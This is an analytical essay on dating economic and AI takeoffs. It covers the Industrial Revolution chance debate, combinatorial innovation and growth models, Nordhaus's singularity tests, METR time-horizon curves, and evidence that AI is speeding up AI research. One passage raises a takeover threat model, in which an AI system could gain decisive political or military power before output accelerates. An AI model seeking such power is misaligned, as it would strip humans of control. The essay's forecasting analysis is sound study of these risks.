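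France could plausibly have industrialized first. It granted more patents than England in the first half of the eighteenth century, and French inventors came close to beating Hargreaves at least twice in the 1740s and 1750s. Total production grew by 69% in France and 67% in Britain between 1700 and 1780, according to Rostow's figures. Crafts did not claim that France was more likely to be first, or that the Industrial Revolution was pure accident.

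### How likely was a French lead?

Ralph Davis, one of the historians Crafts quotes, admitted that his profession "instinctively recoils" from explanations based on chance. Landes was still debating the matter with Crafts two decades later in *Some further thoughts on accident in history* (1995).

Voigtländer and Voth (2006) replied in *Why England?* with a numerical model of a farming and manufacturing economy, in which random harvests push incomes up and down. When people are richer, they spend more on manufactures, producers use more machinery, and the machinery improves with use. England started with an advantage because late marriage held down births and kept incomes fairly high. A run of good harvests was therefore more likely to start lasting growth there than in a poorer country.

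Voigtländer and Voth then changed the parameters to represent other countries and ran the model many times. France industrialised faster than Britain in fewer than 25% of cases, and China had only a minimal chance of escaping stagnation. Britain's actual performance was in the upper half of the model's range for it, so Britain was somewhat lucky as well as favoured.

This answers Crafts better than another list of English advantages would, but it doesn't settle the question. Luck enters their model through the weather, whereas Crafts was writing about luck in invention. They also chose parameters partly to match England's transition up to 1850, and Crafts thought the odds could not be inferred from that result. If a few lucky inventions mattered a great deal, France's chances could have been better than one in four.

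Crafts later discussed advantages that helped British productivity grow, in *Industrialization* (2014). This is consistent with his earlier argument, which allowed for such advantages and objected only to inferring them from the result. The economist Chris Blattman goes further, suggesting that "maybe it's all in the error term" and that China might have industrialised first if a tree had fallen on the inventor of the steam engine. He points out that even 200 years is a short time in the history of technology, but this is little help to a forecaster who wants to know whether a takeoff will come in 2050 or 2250.

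### New goods from old ones

Crafts described invention as a random search but did not specify a model of it. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, proposed one that fits on a single line. They assume that people make new goods by modifying an existing one or by combining two, three or four. An aeroplane, for example, combines a glider with an internal combustion engine. If M is the number of different kinds of goods, then in each period

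increase in M = P × (α₁ × single goods + α₂ × pairs + α₃ × triples + α₄ × sets of four)

Each α is the relative chance that a combination of that size produces a useful new good, and larger combinations are less likely to do so. P scales all these chances, so it measures how easy innovation is in general.

The chances stay fixed, but the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of goods. Ten goods can form 45 pairs and 210 sets of four, while a hundred goods can form 4,950 pairs and 3.9 million sets of four. For a long time there is little to combine, so few new goods appear. But each new good adds more possible combinations than the last one did, and eventually new goods arrive very rapidly.

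Koppl and colleagues say that takeoff comes "with probability one". If P is above zero and people never lose goods, another new good always arrives eventually, and the waits shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite time. (The equation above moves in steps, so M is strictly finite in every period. *The TAP equation* (2022), a study of the same type of model, treats this as an artefact of using steps, and finds that continuous versions do become infinite at a finite date.)

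On this account, the Industrial Revolution needs no special cause such as Calvinism, the English constitution or a new respect for trade. The same process had been running since people first made tools from several parts, perhaps 300,000 years ago, and Koppl and colleagues call its takeoff in England around 1800 "largely accidental". In the model, bad institutions only lower P, which can delay takeoff but can't prevent it. Koppl and colleagues retell a story from the Roman writer Petronius in which an emperor has the inventor of unbreakable glass killed in case the invention makes gold worthless.

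The certainty of a takeoff depends on the assumption that the chances of success are fixed. If only pairs count, and each pair's chance of success falls in proportion to 1/M (where M is the number of goods) because useful combinations become rarer as goods multiply, then growth is only exponential. The number of pairs grows roughly as M², so the yearly increase is proportional to M. The equation also treats the world as a whole, without separate countries, so it can't be used to test the reasonable interpretation that the takeoff could have happened elsewhere.

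Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, made the arrival of new goods random and allowed old ones to disappear, as bone tools did in Tasmania. Because goods can be lost, takeoff is no longer certain. They prove that the number of goods must either explode or fall to zero, so a society that starts with very few goods may lose them all before combinations become plentiful.

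### How the date depends on P

Without losses, the average time to the explosion is proportional to 1/P, and Steel and colleagues give an exact formula for it. In their example, the economy starts with ten goods, and a set of i goods gives rise to a new one at a rate of P × 0.01^i. The table applies the formula to three values of P, treating the unit of time as a year.

| Number of goods | Average year reached, P = 1 | P = 0.5 | P = 0.1 |
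|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 67 | 135 | 674 |
| 100 | 195 | 390 | 1,950 |
| 500 | 241 | 482 | 2,410 |
| Infinite | 242 | 483 | 2,417 |
| Standard deviation of the last date | 28 | 56 | 278 |

(The paper prints a standard deviation of 12 for the first column, but its own formula gives 28.)

All three economies follow a path of the same shape to takeoff. P changes only the time scale, so takeoff comes after two and a half centuries in one economy and after more than two millennia in another. At P = 1, the first doubling takes 67 years, while growth from 500 goods to infinity takes less than nine months.

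An observer can learn little about P from the quiet period. Suppose an economist in the first economy has recorded the first ten new goods and knows everything about the model except P. Ten random arrivals determine their underlying rate only to within about a third. With an average of 174 years left before takeoff, the error in P alone shifts the forecast by about 55 years either way, and the random timing of later arrivals adds further uncertainty.

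The starting number of goods can matter even more. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) derives the takeoff date for a version of the model in which combinations of every size are equally likely to work. The wait for takeoff is proportional to 2^(−M₀), where M₀ is the number of goods at the start, so one extra good halves it. Historians can't count ancient goods nearly that accurately. Koppl and colleagues offer both 50 and 88 as suitable starting values for the year 1.

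They chose their constants so that the model's world output would roughly follow the estimates from the year 1 to 2015, and they used historical population figures as an input. The takeoff comes at about the right time because they fitted the model to make it do so. They acknowledge that they have taken on the "relatively easy task" of explaining the past.

### Does unified growth theory predict the date?

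Takeoff is also built into some more elaborate economic models. Unified growth theory uses one set of equations to describe an economy's path from stagnation to modern growth. In Oded Galor and David Weil's version, a growing population gradually speeds up technical progress. Eventually progress is fast enough that parents choose to have fewer children and educate them better, which speeds up progress further.

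Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, published in 2001, is unusually open about the difference between direction and date. In his model, Kremer's loop between population and ideas has to overcome a limited supply of land. Living standards eventually take off if

λσ/(1 − φ) > 1 − β

Here λ measures how much extra researchers add to the flow of ideas, σ how much ideas add to output, and φ how much past discoveries help or hinder new ones. The right-hand side, 1 − β, is land's share in production. With Jones's values of 3/4 for λ, 1 for σ and 1/3 for land's share, the condition holds for any φ above −1.25, so the takeoff would still come even if past discoveries made new ones considerably harder to find.

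The date is much less robust, and Jones calls it "quite sensitive" to the parameters and to outside shocks. In his simulation, people produce 110,000 times as many new ideas a year in the twentieth century as in 25,000 BCE. A larger population accounts for a factor of 108, and help from earlier discoveries for a factor of 4. The remaining factor of 245 comes from a rise in the share of output that goes to inventors, which Jones uses to represent better property rights. Without the improvement he measures in the twentieth century, his Industrial Revolution would have come more than 300 years later.

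The model does not explain that improvement. Jones adds it, along with temporary falls in productivity like those that wars and famines might cause, to make the simulated population match the record exactly. Some of his parameters are also strictly unidentified, because for any value of σ there is a φ that gives the same history of population, consumption and productivity.

In another well-known model, by Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott, people start with a farming technology while an industrial one improves unused. *Understanding growth in Europe 1700–1870* (2009) gives the assumed productivity growth per 35-year generation as 3.2% for the farming technology and 52% for the industrial one. Eventually the industrial technology becomes worth using, and the Industrial Revolution begins.

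The date then depends on how productive the industrial technology was at the start. If its productivity grows 52% a generation, starting at a tenth of the assumed level would delay the switch by five or six generations, or roughly two centuries. Nobody can measure the productivity of a technology that was not in use, so a modeller can move the takeoff by centuries without contradicting any record.

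Economists therefore mostly choose the parameters of these models to match the date. To predict it, they would have to estimate the parameters from data up to, say, 1600 and then see when the model takes off. The models can still be right about the mechanism and the order of events, for example that population growth first rises with income and later falls. Voigtländer and Voth, who build on this theory, credit it with a consistent account of the escape from stagnation but think it does remarkably little to explain why some countries escaped so much earlier than others.

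### Random improvements in AI research

In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (October 2026) worked out how uncertain chance alone can make the date of a future takeoff. They study an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and each improvement speeds up the search for the next.

Let A be the capability of the software. The next improvement arrives after a random wait, which on average lasts

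1/(κ·A^ε)

where κ sets the overall pace. The improvement then multiplies A by some factor, such as 2. The exponent ε plays the same part as the growth exponent B. It equals the benefit of extra research effort minus the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If ε is above zero, the waits shrink fast enough for an explosion to be certain. If it is zero or below, an explosion is impossible. Within the model, luck affects when the explosion happens but never whether it does.

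For their main example, Li and colleagues take ε = 0.39 from another paper on the subject and assume that each improvement doubles capability. Each wait is then on average 0.76 times as long as the one before. The expected waits add up to 1/(1 − 0.76) times the current one, or 4.22 times using the unrounded ratio. The 5% to 95% range for the total wait is 2.1 to 7.1 times the current expected doubling time. The table starts with an expected doubling time of 4.5 months.

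| Doublings so far | Expected wait for the next (months) | Expected time to explosion (months) | 5% to 95% range (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 19.0 | 9.7–31.9 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 4.9 | 2.5–8.3 |
| 9 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 0.85–2.8 |

The forecast range narrows greatly in calendar time, but in every row its top is about 3.3 times its bottom. After each doubling, all the expected future waits shrink by the same factor, so the rest of the process is the same as the whole, only faster. Earlier waits don't improve the forecast further, because the observer already knows the parameters and future waits are independent of past ones. The time already spent waiting for the next doubling doesn't improve it either. The forecast date moves later each day until that doubling arrives, then jumps earlier.

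According to Li and colleagues, a government that needs twelve months to prepare and wants a 95% chance of finishing before the explosion must start while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. In the example, the expected doubling time begins at 4.5 months, so that point has already passed.

The uncertainty is large here because a few big improvements account for most of the progress. If each improvement raises capability by only 1%, and initial progress is just as fast, the explosion takes 16.7 months on average and the 5% to 95% range narrows to 15.5–17.9 months, because good and bad luck largely cancel over so many small steps. If each improvement is tenfold, the range is 6.9–57 months. The relative uncertainty never shrinks in any of these cases, but it starts small when the improvements are small. Li and colleagues can't directly measure the size of an improvement,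 so they can't tell from the model how much luck would matter.

### When the expected wait is infinite

So far the exponent ε has been known. If it is uncertain and could be close to zero, the average wait for an explosion becomes infinite, even when everyone agrees that ε is positive and the explosion is certain.

Without random arrivals, the wait is 1/(ε·g), as it is for B, so dividing ε by ten makes it ten times as long. With a doubling time of 4.5 months, an ε of 0.0039 would mean a wait of about 139 years.

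Suppose that all small positive values of ε are about equally likely. Values between 0.001 and 0.01 are then a tenth as probable as values between 0.01 and 0.1, but the waits are ten times as long, so both ranges add the same amount to the average wait. So does the range from 0.0001 to 0.001, and so on without end, so the average wait is infinite.

For large t, the chance of waiting longer than t falls in proportion to 1/t, so doubling t only halves the chance. This 1/t tail comes from not knowing ε. If ε were known, the random timing of arrivals would make very long waits exponentially rare. Better evidence could therefore remove the tail by ruling out values of ε near zero, but the timing of arrivals would still be random.

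To illustrate the tail, Li and colleagues use a published estimate of the ratio of the benefit of extra research effort to the rate at which ideas get harder to find. An explosion requires a ratio above 1. The estimate's 90% range is 0.727 to 2.094, and the smooth distribution they fit to it gives a 74% chance that the ratio exceeds 1. If it does, the median wait is 17.3 months, but the average wait is infinite. There is a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of waiting more than ten.

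Li and colleagues warn that none of these figures is a forecast of AI development. The calculation doesn't show that the estimated range is right. The model leaves out limits on computing power and data, and it assumes that ε stays constant and that every improvement raises capability.

An explosion is certain only if improvements take effect at once. Li and colleagues prove that Ord's point about delays holds for their own equation. Any fixed delay before new software can help with research removes the singularity and leaves double-exponential growth. With a three-month delay and their central parameters, the logarithm of capability eventually doubles about every 6.4 months.

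## Dating an AI-driven takeoff from current data

Recent data should be better than ancient population figures for dating an AI-driven takeoff, because government statisticians measure output, investment and wages every few months, and researchers test new AI systems soon after release. But these records cover only years or decades, and forecasters still have to choose a curve to extend them.

### Nordhaus's six tests

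In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017, final version 2021), the economist William Nordhaus lists signs that should appear in economic statistics as a takeoff approaches. He uses "singularity" to mean growth above 20% a year, not infinite output.

The cost of computing fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014, yet economic growth didn't rise to match. Nordhaus argues that this is because production also needs labour, energy and materials. Cheap computing can transform growth only if firms can easily substitute it for those other inputs. Economists measure how easily they can do so with the elasticity of substitution. When computing gets cheaper, firms spend a larger share of their budgets on it if the elasticity is above 1 and a smaller share if it is below 1, in which case further progress in computing matters less and less.

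In his model, labour and information capital (computers and software) produce everything:

output growth = α × (growth in the amount of capital + improvement in its quality) + (1 − α) × growth in labour

Here α is capital's share of income. With an elasticity above 1, α rises towards 100%. Firms buy capital out of output, so growth in output then adds capital, which raises output further. Nordhaus simulated an economy with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital whose quality improves by 10% a year. Growth took about 70 years to become explosive, passing 20% a year when α reached about 80%.

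He then applied six tests to US data, most of which end between 2012 and 2015.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What the data showed | Result | Date implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Close to 1 | Ambiguous | None |
| Rising productivity growth | Peak in the 1950s, 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Fail | None |
| Rising capital share of income | Up nearly 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Pass | About 2100 |
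| Capital growing ever faster than output | Ratio falling slowly since 1960 | Fail | None |
| Rising information share of all capital | Rising, mainly through software and other intellectual property | Pass | Over a century away |
| Productivity surging outside the computer industry, a sign of unmeasured gains | No broad surge | Fail | None |

Nordhaus also checked whether consumers were shifting their spending towards the goods whose prices were falling fastest. Across 89 categories of US consumption since 1929, spending had shifted slightly away from those goods, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

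Nordhaus gets the date of 2100 by extending a linear trend. Capital's share of income was about 40% in the mid-2010s, and if it rose by 0.47 percentage points a year, it would reach 80% in 85 years. He allows 20 years either way. At the slower rate since 1990, about 0.2 points a year, the share would not reach 80% until after 2200. A linear trend is also an odd choice, because in his own model the forces that raise the share get stronger with time. If the yearly rise doubled every twenty years, the share would reach 80% in about 2055. The tests are good evidence that no takeoff was under way by 2015, but they are little help in predicting when one might come.

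### The tests with data to 2026

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* uses 12 indicators, including three of Nordhaus's tests. In July 2026, it rated two as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild evidence and six as neutral, and found "no decisive evidence" overall.

| Rating | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
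| Mild | Real interest rates; information equipment as a share of all equipment; software relative to research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output, of labour productivity and of total productivity; two measures of capital's share in supply chains; energy consumption |

To rate an indicator, the lab fits a trend to data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and simulates what might have followed if the trend had gone flat in 2010. The lab calls the evidence strong if the latest one-year average is higher than 95% of the simulated values, and mild if it is higher than between 80% and 95% of them. An old trend that continues can therefore count as evidence. The lab describes both of its strong indicators as continuing their historical rise, so neither rating shows that anything changed when modern AI arrived.

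If nothing had changed, 12 independent indicators would still produce an average of 0.6 strong ratings and 1.8 mild ones by chance. The actual counts are higher, at two strong and four mild, but several of the indicators overlap, so they aren't 12 separate pieces of evidence.

Economists also disagree about which way some indicators should move. Nordhaus expected the ratio of capital to output to rise before a singularity. The Stanford lab dropped this test because machines that can build and run other machines should eventually produce more output per unit of capital, which would lower the ratio.

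Even capital's share is hard to interpret. Haver Analytics, an economic data company, calculated labour's share of US business income up to early 2026 and found that the AI boom had not yet lowered it. Haver excluded taxes on production and imports from total income, whereas the official figures include them. The official labour share therefore falls when customs duties rise, as they recently have, even if machines have replaced no workers.

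Productivity is also in dispute. In *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that US productivity growth doubled in 2025. He thinks the economy has entered the "harvest phase" of a J-curve, in which a new technology first absorbs time and money while firms reorganise around it and only later raises measured output. Five months later, the tracker run by the Stanford lab he directs still rated productivity growth as neutral. Both readings are defensible, because one good year is weak evidence of a lasting change.

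### Why GDP may respond late

Growth figures fluctuate, so even a real acceleration takes time to recognise. Suppose yearly growth varies around its average by about 2 percentage points, independently from year to year, and an economist wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm and at most a 5% chance of missing a real rise. Detecting a permanent rise from 3% to 4% would then take about 43 years of data. A rise from 3% to 6% would take about five years, and a rise from 3% to 13% would be detectable within one year.

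AI capabilities also take time to affect the economy. At first the most capable systems may cost too much for most jobs. Firms have to reorganise, and new products need factories, testing and permission from regulators. A government or company might keep its best systems for itself. The first AI system able to run a factory could therefore appear years before GDP accelerates, so the date of the acceleration should not be read as the date when AI reached that capability.

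The delay matters most to people who worry about losing control of AI. An AI system, or a small group using one, might gain decisive political or military power with far fewer machines than it would take to accelerate the world economy. European colonial expansion is a partial precedent for power shifting before world output rises much. By 1700, European states ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet in Roodman's series world output had grown by only 0.13% a year over the previous century.

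Growth could also speed up first. Cheap, widely used AI systems might raise it well before anyone builds a system that could take over AI research or defeat a government. Rapid growth would then be an early warning of such a system, but nobody knows which order to expect.

Real interest rates might signal a takeoff before output does. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so lenders can demand higher rates before the extra output exists. The Stanford lab considers current interest rates mild evidence. But government borrowing and other ordinary causes can also raise them.

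### How many improvements reveal an acceleration

An observer who could watch AI research directly would avoid the delay in GDP, but would still need time to recognise an acceleration. Li and colleagues calculated how much time, using their model of an intelligence explosion in which improvements arrive at random.

In the model, an observer records the waits between improvements and decides whether growth is steady, with the same average wait each time, or accelerating, with each average wait shorter than the last by a constant factor. The observer knows the starting pace and that factor, decides only once, and accepts a 5% chance of error whichever is true.

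Let ℓ be the amount by which each improvement raises the logarithm of the pace. After k improvements, an accelerating process is kℓ ahead of a steady one. A single random wait is too variable to show this, but the evidence adds up roughly as the sum of the squared differences:

ℓ² × (1² + 2² + … + n²) ≈ ℓ²n³/3

For a 5% error rate, the two explanations must lie 2 × 1.645 standard deviations apart. Setting the square root of the total equal to that distance gives

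n ≈ 3.19 / ℓ^(2/3)

The last section used a growth exponent of 0.39. If each improvement doubles capability, ℓ is 0.39 × log 2, or 0.27, and the observer needs about eight improvements. By then, nearly nine tenths of the expected time to the explosion has passed. If each improvement raises capability by 10%, ℓ is 0.037 and the observer needs about 29 improvements, by which time about two thirds of the expected time has passed.

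The formula is approximate and most accurate when ℓ is small. Li and colleagues also calculated exact counts, which are slightly higher. The table uses the exact counts and an initial doubling time of 4.5 months.

| Effect of each improvement on capability | Improvements needed | Expected time already gone | Expected months left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% increase | 130 | 40% | 10.1 |
| 10% increase | 30 | 67% | 5.6 |
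| Doubling | 9 | 91% | 1.7 |
| Tenfold increase | 5 | 99% | 0.3 |

Small, frequent improvements give much earlier warning than large, infrequent ones. An observer who sees only major model releases, each far better than the last, is closer to the bottom of the table than one who sees every minor advance inside a laboratory.

This is the best case for someone who has only the waiting times. An observer who doesn't know the starting pace would probably need about 1.6 times as many improvements, though Li and colleagues have not proved this figure. For doublings, that would leave about 4% of the expected time. If the observer doesn't know how strong the acceleration might be, no fixed number of improvements is enough, because a very weak acceleration looks like steady growth. Repeating the test after every improvement also creates more chances of a false alarm.

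It can also be hard to know what counts as an improvement. Li and colleagues mention that in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an AI model and withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. However, real observers can measure what AI systems can do and how much research they carry out, as well as waiting times.

### Curves through METR's task lengths

A closely watched measure of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives each system tasks that people have also attempted and estimates its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks the system has a 50% chance of completing. In 2025, METR found that the time horizons of leading systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

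METR concluded that an exponential curve fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani challenged this in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They fitted a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, to 15 systems from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. The curve's inflection point, where growth begins to slow, fell on 6 June 2025.

The sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. That comparison is biased towards the sigmoid, because Ge and colleagues fitted it by minimising errors in the horizon itself, while METR minimised errors in the horizon's logarithm. METR's method gives a ten-minute error far more weight when the horizon is five minutes than when it is two hours. In Ge and colleagues' method, the few longest horizons have the most influence on the fit. Ge and colleagues accept that the comparison is unfair and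 present the sigmoid as a plausible alternative, not a rigorous forecast.

A sigmoid is halfway to its ceiling at its inflection point, so this one implied that horizons would never much exceed twice their June 2025 level. If horizons doubled every seven months, METR's slowest rate, they would pass that ceiling in early 2026.

Ge and colleagues' second model treats capability as the product of two sigmoids, one for the underlying language model and one for the reasoning training that companies began adding in 2024. The first sigmoid reaches its inflection point in November 2024 and the second in June 2026. The model stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off, unless a new breakthrough starts another sigmoid.

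Later measurements favour continued growth. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results on 20 November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

| Curve | Forecast | How it has done by late 2026 |
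|---|---|---|
| Exponential from 2019 | Doubling every seven months | Right about continued growth, but recent growth has been faster |
| Single sigmoid | Ceiling at about twice the level of June 2025 | Wrong |
| Two sigmoids | Levelling off after mid-2026 | No levelling off so far, after only a few months |
| Superexponential | Doubling times that keep shrinking | Doubling times have shortened, but perhaps only once |

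Either a superexponential curve or two exponentials joined at a break can explain the faster recent growth. In early 2026, a forum post called *METR Time Horizons* put growth at tenfold a year, a doubling every 3.6 months, though commenters suspected measurement noise. The choice of curve greatly affects the date. Suppose horizons now double in four months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the curve reaches a singularity in 40 months, because infinitely many doublings fit into that time. If each takes 5% less, the singularity comes in 80 months, and if the doubling time stays constant, there is no singularity.

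The shape of the curve also depends on the unit of measurement. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyses 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and finds that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a system's underlying skill improved steadily, its measured horizon would grow quickly up to about 30 minutes and then more slowly.

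The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times changes the doubling time by less than 10%. A systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about 1.2 doublings. At doubling times of four to seven months, that would change the date of reaching any given horizon by only five to eight months. An error in the doubling time matters more for distant goals. Reaching a horizon 32 times longer takes 20 months if horizons double every four months and 35 months if they double every seven. The reanalysis leaves open one serious possibility, that METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time.

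Measuring AI progress is also getting harder. METR (2026) said in January that even its enlarged set had relatively few tasks that the newest systems could not do. The November update therefore added longer and more open-ended tasks. For one task, METR researchers asked AI systems to design new evaluations and judged none of the results useful. Systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An exponential fitted to coding tasks may not describe progress on this kind of work. This matters for AI research because choosing what to study takes judgement.

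In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam makes a related objection using data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI at work. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend implied. If Naam is right, a date read off METR's chart would be too early for real research, even if the chart is accurate for the tasks it covers.

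### Measuring the feedback itself

In the simplest model from the last section, the time left before an explosion is 1/(ε·g), where g is the present rate of progress and ε is the strength of the feedback. Capability trends are mainly evidence about g. A forecaster also needs ε to get a date, and has to estimate it from evidence about how AI improves AI.

One source of evidence is the share of AI research that AI performs. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call AI's acceleration of AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains. OpenAI reported that by mid-August its coding agents were running for 3.1 workdays per human workday. Li and colleagues caution that running time doesn't measure how much research the agents accomplish.

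METR looked more closely at Anthropic, spending 11 weeks studying its internal data. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, by Rodriguez, explains the findings (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors). By October 2026 Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI's help with research. It ruled out more computing power as the cause, and it thought new hires, new data or a research breakthrough could not explain why the speed-up had lasted.

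This is the most direct evidence so far that the feedback has begun, but outsiders can't fully check it. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% from the public version. The break in the trend around October 2025 also depends partly on three unreleased models. From public models alone, an analyst could argue that capability jumped once, with no lasting change in the rate of progress.

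Doubling the rate of progress halves the remaining time if ε stays the same. The remaining time therefore varies by a factor of about 2.3 across the range of 1.3 to 3. The uncertainty about ε is far larger, because ε may be negative, in which case no explosion happens.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) tries to estimate the strength of the feedback. Its model divides AI progress into capability, which lets AI perform a larger share of research tasks, and efficiency, which lets the same computers do more work on the tasks already automated. With a fixed supply of computers and human researchers, both must improve fast enough for an explosion. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that only people can do eventually hold up research, and if only capability improves, the same computing power is spread over more tasks.

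Each part's return to research effort is the number of times that part doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. An explosion requires both returns to exceed 1.

| Part of AI progress | Estimated return | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

The capability estimate relies partly on METR's time horizons, so it shares their weaknesses. When Tadepalli drew each input at random from its range of uncertainty, an explosion followed in 49% of cases. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of them.

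Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, while learning all the other inputs would remove 24%. An explosion occurred in none of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of about ten.

A better estimate would narrow the date as well. As a rough illustration, the efficiency return can go into the formula that Li and colleagues use, with their other constants. The wait is about 92 months at a return of 1.07, 17 months at 1.39 and 4 months at 2.52. (The calculation assumes that the capability condition holds and that the feedback keeps the same strength throughout.)

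The share of tasks that AI can do is less informative by itself, because its effect depends on how well abundant work on some tasks makes up for scarce work on others. With half the tasks automated and unlimited computing power, total research capacity could at most double if every task were needed in fixed proportions, but could rise about sixfold with the substitutability that Tadepalli assumes. A report that AI does half of a company's research would be consistent with either result.

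These estimates cover only software. Tadepalli holds the number of computers fixed and leaves out the possibility that a shortage of computing power for training or experiments slows progress. A takeoff of the whole economy would also require machines to build chips, power stations and more machines. The Stanford lab therefore measures the share of spending on a product that goes to the owners of capital across its whole supply chain. Suppose a firm sells a chip for $100, of which $30 goes to its workers, $40 to its owners and $30 to a supplier. If the supplier pays $20 to workers and $10 to owners, capital's share is 50%. A share of 100% would mean that machines could reproduce themselves without human work.

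In electronics, the capital share (α) is flat or falling slightly, so there is no sign yet that production is coming to need people less. A later rise in α could still change growth abruptly. In Nordhaus's equation, if capital grows as fast as output, an extra 1% a year of improvement in capital adds α/(1 − α) percentage points to annual output growth. That is 1 point when α is 50%, 4 when it is 80% and 19 when it is 95%. Automating the last few human tasks would therefore affect growth more than automating the many before them, and a slow trend in α gives little idea of how long those last tasks will take to automate.

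Of the three kinds of evidence, better data on returns to research effort would narrow the date of a software explosion the most. Measurements of AI's share of research would help confirm that one was under way. The supply-chain share would be more useful for estimating when growth in software could become growth in physical output, but it may hardly change until late.

### Forecasts in late 2026

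Some of the earliest dates come from extending the Anthropic findings. The blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* suggests that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Its author expects this to go badly but says the estimates could be wrong, bottlenecks could appear, or companies or governments could stop the process.

The post also reports that the speed-up is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research accelerates rapidly. Naam argues that AI is behind the same scenario and falling further behind. They disagree partly because they use different measures, one based on test scores for Anthropic's models and the other on the length of real tasks inside OpenAI. Naam rejects other dates but does not offer his own.

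Tadepalli's October estimate, a 49% chance that a software explosion is possible at all under recent trends, lies between these views. We can't tell from it whether the explosion would come in 2027 or 2037.

Sarma and colleagues compared broader forecasts early in 2026, focusing on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Some leaders of AI companies expected AGI within one to four years. Prediction markets and models based on computing power mostly gave dates in the 2030s. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. Roodman's median date for infinite output is also 2047, but the two forecasts concern different events and use different methods.

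The same survey gave a median of 2116 for the full automation of labour, 69 years later. Some of that gap probably reflects the wording of the questions, since Sarma and colleagues note that framing alone can move answers by ten to fifteen years. But it also shows that many researchers expected the economy to take a long time to use what AI could already do. A forecaster could therefore agree with the early dates for AI research and still expect ordinary GDP growth for decades. Nordhaus's date of about 2100 is for growth of 20% a year, so the automation of AI research in 2027 would not by itself contradict it.
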